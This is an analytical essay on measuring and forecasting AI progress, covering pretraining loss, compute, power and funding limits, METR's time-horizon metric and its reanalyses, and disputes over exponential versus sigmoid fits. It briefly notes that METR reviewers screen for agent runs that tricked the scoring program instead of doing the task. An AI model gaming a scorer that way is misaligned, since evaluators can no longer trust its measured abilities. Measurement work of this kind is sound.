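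Anthropic's curve bends much less. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, scored 0.237, and its best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. Loss therefore fell about twice as fast from April to November as it had before. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies use different test data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

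Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes current models useful. After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Companies measure the loss before this stage, so it doesn't reflect the gains. The capability scores of four OpenAI models show how large these gains can be. The scores are Anthropic's, on a scale that combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives similar ones.

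| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores lower than o1 or o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A planner who followed only the loss curve from 2024 to 2025 would have seen almost no progress during a period of rapid improvement.

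Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November 2026. At the 2026 pace, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace, it would take one and a half to two and a half years. Knowing the date would not tell us what the capabilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

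The measure might also become less reliable if companies agreed to limit it, as Pachocki proposes. Kaplan objects that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

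### Limits on further growth

Electricity is unlikely to limit a single training run at Anthropic's present scale. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s uses about 0.1 terawatt-hours, including cooling and other equipment. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). A run of 10^28 operations would need about 10 terawatt-hours, or about four gigawatts for 100 days. Supplying that much power in one place would be very hard, though newer chips would need less.

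The limit on total AI computing is tighter. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). If AI used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, it would use nearly five times as much in 2030. If chips also keep doing about 40% more operations per unit of energy each year, total AI computing could grow about 26-fold in those five years, or 1.9-fold a year.

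That would be a marked slowdown. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the combined computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The energy agency lists shortages of chip packaging and memory among the obstacles, along with delays in connecting data centres to the grid, so chip supply could limit growth even where there is enough power. Individual training runs could still grow faster than the total for a while if companies gave them a larger share of their chips, but that would leave fewer chips for customers and research.

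Funding may last a little longer than sceptics expect, but not at the current growth rate. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report in The Information that Anthropic has arranged $517 billion of computing deals and puts OpenAI's total at $750 billion. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from its recent level of about $40 billion, it would spend $517 billion in a little over two years, and by late 2029 it would be spending more than $2.5 trillion a year. Investors could also lose confidence before then. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank warned in November 2026 that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

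Training text is also running short. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By 2025 Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Developers use additional compute most efficiently by enlarging the model and its training data together, so a run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times the text. One such increase from 36 trillion tokens would require about 360 trillion, more than the estimated supply. Developers can reuse text, generate new text with existing models, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which depends more on tasks than on text. All three take compute, so a shortage of text makes chips and power more important.

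A slowdown in compute growth is therefore a reasonable assumption for a five-year project. More of the growth in capabilities would then have to come from algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have measured less well than compute. Efficiency gains could also slow, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. McCandlish expects them to speed up instead, because AI is doing more of the research on algorithms and may find improvements faster even if training runs stay the same size.

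## METR's time horizon

Compute and algorithmic efficiency are inputs to a model. Planners also need a measure of what the finished model can do, and the one most people cite is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because a high benchmark score had no clear meaning outside the benchmark. The time horizon expresses ability in a familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person.

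METR chose to measure task length because of how models were failing. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, AI agents often had the skills for each step of a task but had trouble stringing many steps together. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to work through many steps on its own.) Models at the time nearly always completed tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but seldom completed those that take more than about four hours.

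### From working times to a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives examples ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. This makes the tasks verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the results quickly.

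METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. About four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours.

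Agents get the same instructions and normally attempt each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which an agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. A two-hour task counts as two hours long even though an agent that completes it is usually several times faster than a person.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The S-curves in arguments about growth are also logistic, but they show a quantity changing over the years. METR's curve describes one model at one date, and it falls as tasks get longer:

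p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

In February 2026 METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is about 14, which makes b about 0.53. With these values the curve predicts:

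| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 63 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 58% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is gentle. Making a task somewhat shorter barely improves the chance of success, so a task has to be one fourteenth as long to raise that chance from 50% to 80%. If b were 1, a quarter of the length would be enough. The fitted curve puts the horizon for 99% success at about nine seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

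A different curve would give a much smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly five hours for Opus 4.6. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared such a curve with METR's on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves produced similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark and warns against reading them as fixed properties of a model.

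The gentle slope probably reflects how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for an AI. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A user therefore can't rely on retrying a failed task at the 50% horizon, because many of the failures will repeat.

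The two horizons also don't always grow together. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.6, released six months later, had a 50% horizon more than six times as long but an 80% horizon only 2.5 times as long. Some of this difference may be error. METR tested GPT-5 on an older set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, after which the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. METR says the two trends have been very similar in the longer run. Still, designers who need a reliable product would do better to follow the 80% figure.

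### How much of the speed-up is real

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR also rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing, although others have since fitted one.

The revision of January 2026 gave a faster rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and published doubling times for the old and new tasks side by side:

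| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old results for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The old tasks stayed the same, so the fall in their column from 196 days to 109 shows faster growth on a fixed test. The differences between the columns come mostly from the change of tasks. The move from "seven months" in 2025 to "131 days" in 2026 might suggest to a planner that growth sped up by half, from 1.9 doublings a year to 2.8. Only a little over a third of that increase appears on the old tasks. The rest came with the new tasks and a slightly different selection of models.

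Two models show how this happened. On the old tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, about 16 times as long. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 59. Neither model had changed, but the measured gap between them had grown by almost two doublings. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also switched testing software at the same time, which had a smaller effect.

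The faster growth on the old tasks is harder to dismiss. Ryan Greenblatt noticed it in August 2025, before the revision. On those tasks, the horizon doubled 3.4 times a year from 2024, compared with 1.9 times a year over the whole period. But the faster rate covers only about two years of models, and people chose 2024 as the starting point after seeing the data.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, in METR's November 2026 update, the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is 16% shorter than January's estimate of 131 days. But the change of tasks in January had alone shortened the doubling time by 21%, and METR changed the tasks again in November. The 95% confidence interval for January's estimate, 107 to 161 days, also includes 110. The update is therefore good evidence that fast growth continued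 through 2026, but weak evidence that it sped up.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but the original paper found seven. Four months is close to the doubling time for models released since 2023. Over a five-year project, a doubling time of 131 days gives about 16,000-fold growth, compared with 380-fold at seven months.

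### Running out of long tasks

As the time horizon grew, METR had fewer tasks long enough to measure it. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of tasks in the whole collection.

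In February Opus 4.6 solved most of METR's long tasks. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and a slight change in the curve's slope moves that point a long way. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

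The human times have problems that bias them in opposite directions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that METR counts only successful attempts, and that a single success is enough to set a task's length. People who would have needed much longer often give up or fail, so the average comes out too low. METR itself thinks its times are probably too high, because the people it hires have never seen the project before, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task much sooner.

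Errors in the task lengths change the doubling time only if they are proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. If every length were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. But suppose the experts are right about one-hour tasks and guess 32 hours for tasks that would really take 16. When the measured horizon goes from one hour to 32, it appears to have doubled five times but has really doubled four times. A doubling time of 3.6 months should then be 4.5. With so few measured times for long tasks, nobody can rule out this kind of error.

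Kinniment and colleagues extended the collection in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. It reports that models did worse on the open-ended tasks. The longer tasks let METR report horizons well beyond 16 hours. Faisal gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the figures for the strongest models now depend even more on estimates of how long tasks would take people.

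Adding longer tasks may soon stop working, because few suitable tasks may exist. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra notes that debugging one failing test is very hard to divide among several people, while a month of software work can be divided quite well, and projects that take years of work nearly always can be. A colleague of hers has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

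If the seven-month doubling trend continues for five years, AI will be able to do tasks of more than two years, but perhaps no real project is a single task of that length. Cotra suggests that agents able to do 80-hour tasks consistently might make steady progress on projects of any size if some agents divided up the work and others did the pieces. She doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. If she is even partly right, the time horizon could become less important once it passes a few weeks, and a designer would need to know how well agents coordinate.

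### Two reanalyses

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined whether human time measures difficulty for an AI. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns METR's curve into a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2 t

In this equation α stands for the model's ability, and every doubling of a task's length makes the task harder by the same amount, β. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log2 t with a flexible curve that never falls. They used the same curve for all 26 models in the data and estimated its shape from the results.

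The curve was close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a longer task is only slightly harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that they weren't fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and their method did better than the old one on all 12. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agree, so the finding is more reason to doubt the early part of the trend than the recent horizons.

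Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores and plotted them over METR's horizons, and the two were almost identical. METR's straight-line method may therefore measure a general ability to do software tasks and express it in minutes and hours. They don't dispute that the plotted numbers have grown exponentially. But their horizons differed from METR's in the 2-to-30-minute range when they used their own curve to convert ability to task length.

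The same thing could happen with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range. Horizons could jump with little improvement in the models if difficulty flattened again, or stall while models were really improving if it rose more steeply. A planner following the chart would misread both the jump and the stall.

Human time can be a poorer guide to difficulty on other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer use, such as working through several programs. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than 30 minutes. Many quick tasks were hard because the agent had to see what was on the screen and respond to it. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It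 expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The other reanalysis deals with errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of November 29, objects that METR treats each task's length as known exactly, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. The post carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation, with these results:

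| What the post examined | Effect |
|---|---|
| Doubling time, in every variation | Changes by less than 10% |
| Uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Failed human attempts, which METR leaves out | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| A systematic error as large as the difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 either way |

With an error of a factor of 2.3, a horizon estimated at 12 hours could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. That error equals 1.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a planner who starts from the wrong level will be about four months early or late, which hardly affects a five-year project. An error in the doubling time would matter far more, but according to this analysis, the doubling time is the more reliable of the two estimates.

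ErnestScribbler names one bias that could still change the result. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people given the easy tasks would have, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they should, and growth would look slower than it was. The post asks METR for the data needed to check this. The analysis also doesn't cover the choice of tasks, which had a much larger effect in January than any of these variations.

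### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Cotra made her January forecast of 24 hours just before METR published its revised doubling times. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th percentile about 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. The table compares these forecasts with simple extrapolations from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025.

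| Basis of the forecast | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as Cotra read it | Somewhat less than 20 hours |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 42 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 116 hours |
| Cotra in March | Over 100 hours |
| Reported in November 2026 | About one working week, or 40 hours |

The January forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and the result was at the 80th percentile of her forecast. She had been right to go above the long-run trend. The March guess looks too high. To get from 40 hours to 100, the horizon would have to double another 1.3 times, which would take nearly five months at the November rate.

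This scoring is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year, a "working week" is approximate, and an error of a factor of 2.3 either way would put the true horizon between 17 and 92 hours. Cotra was also guessing about the tasks in the older collection, and thought agents could already do more than 100 hours' worth of work on some extremely well-specified software projects. Her revision still shows how much one new measurement can change a forecast, since in March she was reacting mainly to the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was itself very uncertain.

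The doubling time of 131 days, published two weeks after her January forecast, would have given the closest forecast. That is partly luck, because the same document also included a doubling time of 89 days, which would have given a forecast almost three times too high. Forecasters had also recently overestimated progress. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

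### What a doubled horizon means

Popular accounts often present the doubling time as growth in general ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the trend the same way.

METR's formula shows how different the two claims are. If h for Opus 4.6 doubles from 14.5 hours to 29 and b stays the same, the chance of success rises from 50% to 59% on a 14.5-hour task and from 80% to 85% on a 63-minute task. Both improvements are useful, but few people would call either one "twice as good".

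Doubling the time horizon can also more than double an agent's usefulness. If a job consists of eight-hour tasks, a modest rise in the success rate might mean that someone can check the agent's work in the evening instead of watching it all day. The value of a longer horizon depends on the job, how serious a failure would be and how easily someone can spot it.

Designers can also work backward to the number of doublings their product needs. Suppose a model succeeds at the product's main task half the time, and the product is useful only at 90%. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 9^(1/b). With the slope for Opus 4.6, that factor is 64, or six doublings. Those would take about 22 months at the November rate and three and a half years at the original seven-month doubling time. With the steeper slope for GPT-5, four doublings would be enough.

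## The case that the curve is flattening

Counting the doublings a product needs helps a designer only if those doublings happen. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that they might not. They fitted a single sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out, whereas METR had reported that such a fit puts it far in the future.

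"Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?" offers the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and says it is not a rigorous forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract makes much the same argument and still disclaims a forecast.

### The ceiling the curve implies

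A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date is enough to estimate the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's horizons for two models released on either side of that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on June 6, the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

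METR tested later models on its revised tasks, which gave GPT-5 a time horizon 1.55 times as long as the old tasks did. Adjusting for this difference raises the ceiling to about 5.3 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (old tasks) | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (revised tasks) | 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Best models reported in November 2026 | about 40 hours | about 7.5 |

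METR added the first of these results, for Opus 4.5, to its chart on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That measurement alone could not rule out the ceiling, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

The result for Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, though it also depends on how METR analyses the data. When METR (2026) excluded the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. Other reasonable success curves that METR tried lower the horizon by up to 35%, to just under eight hours. Errors in the task lengths probably inflate it too, by around 30%, though METR is unsure of the exact amount. Only the largest correction METR considers possible,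 60%, would bring Opus 4.6 below the ceiling. By November the gap above the ceiling was too large for any of these corrections to close.

The doubling times also contradict the curve. In a logistic curve with ceiling K and early growth rate r, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = r · (1 − x/K)

so growth slows from the beginning, and at the inflection point the doubling time is already twice its early value. METR's data show doubling times getting shorter after 2023.

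### Why the fit looked good

Ge and colleagues measured the fit by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between each model's horizon and the curve. The table also gives its square root, which is in minutes, judging by the size of the numbers.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two sigmoids (base model and reasoning) | 204 | 14 |
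| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single sigmoid has a large advantage here because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, and the three combined models were fitted to successes and failures on individual tasks. A model with two exponentials can reproduce a single exponential by setting the second to almost nothing, so it should never fit worse. Yet the one in the last row has an error more than eight times as large, because it was fitted to a different measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

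Squared error in minutes also gives old models almost no weight. A curve that is 10% off for GPT-5, at 138 minutes, has a squared error of about 190 there, while being 100% off for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 8.5 minutes, adds only 72.

A curve can therefore match the recent models while missing the early ones. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes, a midpoint in June 2025 and an early doubling time of 82 days comes within 15% of the horizons of o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. But it puts the horizon of that version of GPT-4 at a minute and a half, and that of GPT-2 at about 40 millionths of a second. The fit is very poor on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters to a planner counting doublings.

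### Base models and reasoning

The second model in the paper is more interesting because it includes a reason for the slowdown. Ge and colleagues separate a model's basic ability from its "reasoning", the ability to work through a problem in written steps, which OpenAI began training explicitly with o1-preview in September 2024. They multiply the two:

h = c1 · b · (1 + c2 · r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the base ability, r is the reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and c1 and c2 are constants. Both b and r follow sigmoids over time, with fitted inflection points at November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was levelling off when reasoning models appeared, and reasoning kept the total rising.

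Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then slows as each component levels off, and finally stops. With three components, the growth rate falls from three times that of a single component to two times, then one, then zero. The theorem explains how a series of S-curves can look exponential for a while, but not why growth sped up in 2024. The fitted model can account for the speedup only because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

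The second model was harder to test in early 2026 because its forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 3 of that year. METR's long-run trend, which starts from GPT-5 and doubles every 196 days, reaches about seven hours by that date. The reasoning curve can at most double after its inflection point, so if base ability has nearly levelled off, the horizon should never go far beyond 15 hours on the old tasks, or about 23 on the revised ones. The reported horizon of 40 hours is well above both limits, but ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, which could reduce 40 hours to about 17. The model is probably wrong about the timing, but another year of data would test it much better.

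Ge and colleagues expect a plateau only if no new breakthrough comes along. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone can explain continued growth afterwards by adding a third sigmoid. To make the forecast testable, they would need to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

### Two curves through the same points

METR rejects logistic fits for the more basic reason that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. When growth has not visibly slowed, small differences in the data therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Two invented curves illustrate the early resemblance, one tripling every year and the other a logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes.

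| Year | Exponential (minutes) | Logistic (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 (today) | 81 | 80 |
| 5 | 243 | 209 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 711 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 958 |

Nobody could tell these curves apart today, but in five years one will be about 20 times as high as the other.

The sensitivity of the ceiling follows from a little algebra. Exactly one logistic curve passes through three measurements y0, y1 and y2 taken at equal intervals, provided growth is slowing, and its ceiling is

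K = (y1² · (y0 + y2) − 2 · y0 · y1 · y2) / (y1² − y0 · y2)

If growth is exactly exponential, y1² equals y0 · y2, so the denominator is zero and there is no ceiling. Close to that point, a tiny change in any measurement changes K enormously. Suppose the first two measurements are 1 and 9 minutes:

| Latest measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 81 minutes | None |
| 80 minutes | 85 hours |
| 77 minutes | 21 hours |
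| 73 minutes | 10 hours |
| 65 minutes | 4 hours |

At 82 minutes, growth would be faster than exponential. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction, so its latest points are too imprecise to locate a ceiling. More points would reduce the random error, but they would help much less with locating a ceiling if they all came from before the curve bends.

A Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar result with real data. It fitted four growth curves to METR's revised data: an exponential, two that could accelerate, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential predicts that models will reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 (95% range March 2028 to May 2029). The accelerating curves reach it around the turn of 2028, and the curve with a ceiling almost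 never does. A member of METR's team replied that the older data, going back to GPT-2, would favour the exponential or something slightly faster.

A better fit to past data therefore can't settle the question, especially when one curve has more parameters to adjust. A fairer test is to score each curve on later measurements, as Farmer and his colleagues did for older technologies. Ge and colleagues asked for this kind of evaluation, and their single sigmoid has now failed it. METR's original exponential, which doubled every seven months, underestimated growth in 2026 but was much closer than the sigmoid.

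### A slowdown in the number of AI systems

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) made an earlier forecast of a slowdown. It counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of interest in AI. The approach resembles Modis's series of S-curves.

| Wave | Fitted midpoint | Systems added in total |
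|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | mid-2024 | 1,665 |

They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the present wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation. Their curve missed the cumulative yearly totals by an average of 3%, compared with 35% for an exponential. The small error is less impressive than it sounds, because a flexible rising curve will usually fit cumulative totals well, and their three-part curve has ten parameters.

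Most of the forecast can't be tested yet. The fitted curve adds about 96 systems a year at its peak in 2024 and about 88 a year at the end of 2026, a drop of 8%. Changes in what people regard as a well-known system could easily hide a drop that small. The rate doesn't fall by half until 2032.

Jin and colleagues checked the result against the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and found a midpoint at the end of 2024. Their fits for individual fields are less convincing. The midpoint for papers on language is in early 2022, so fewer should have appeared each year from then on. But ChatGPT came out that November, and research on language models expanded rapidly.

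The larger problem is that a count of systems doesn't measure what they can do. If developers released 90 notable systems every year, and each year's systems were three times as capable as the previous year's, the total count would grow linearly while capability grew exponentially. A peak in 2024 has been a poor forecast for capability, because the time horizon has grown faster since then than it did before.

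### Slowdowns with a named cause

The claim that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, often used to dismiss AI forecasts, doesn't help a planner unless it comes with a date. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects cases in which forecasters predicted a levelling off too soon. Energy forecasters, for example, kept expecting growth in solar power to flatten, but it continued. The post ranks the sigmoid paper first because the next model released was far off the paper's curve. These examples are hand-picked, and the post also includes one in which growth did level off. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, once the last type of engine had reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

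For a trend that nobody understands, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version the post uses, if a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

a / (a + s)

If the AI trend is dated from 2019, it is seven years old in 2026, and the rule gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years and a 58% chance of surviving a five-year project. But the rule counts from the last time the trend changed, and METR's data suggest a change in 2024. A two-year-old trend has only a 29% chance of lasting five more years. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but its estimate depends on the start date, which the rule doesn't help to choose.

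In early 2026, after METR's revision, some forecasters expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to doubling about every seven months. They attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which at first used such a tiny share of training compute that companies could increase it very quickly without spending much more in total. Suppose the share is 1%, and a company increases its reinforcement learning compute 40-fold a year while its total compute grows fourfold. The share would reach 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as the total.

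A strength of this argument is that it can fail in more than one way. It is wrong if reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute and growth doesn't slow, and it can't explain a slowdown that comes while that share is still small. A curve fitted only to dates can't be checked in these ways. Some also cite limits on power and capital as causes of a slowdown, though these would take effect over a longer period.

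The results for 2026 mostly go against an early slowdown. Starting from the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR gave Opus 4.5 on its revised tasks, different paces lead to these horizons a year later:

| Doubling time during the year | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months throughout | 57 hours |
| 3.5 months for half the year, then 7 | 32 hours |
| 7 months throughout | 17 hours |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 40 hours |

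The reported figure is too uncertain to rule out a slowdown in the second half of the year. However, METR's November update reportedly put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and, according to Newsroom America, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The 80% horizon gives the slowdown more support. It rose from 20 minutes for o3 to 63 minutes for Opus 4.6 in just under ten months, a doubling time of about six months. But the 80% horizon is very sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. When METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. With an 80% horizon of two hours, the doubling time since o3 would be less than four months. The apparent slowdown may therefore come largely from occasional failures on short tasks.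 Those failures still matter to anyone building a product, because users will run into them.

Growth in 2026 also had sources other than reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast early that year, so better pretraining may have made up for any slowdown in gains from reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt had already noticed in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps, which suggests that it affected the trend less directly than the forecast assumed.

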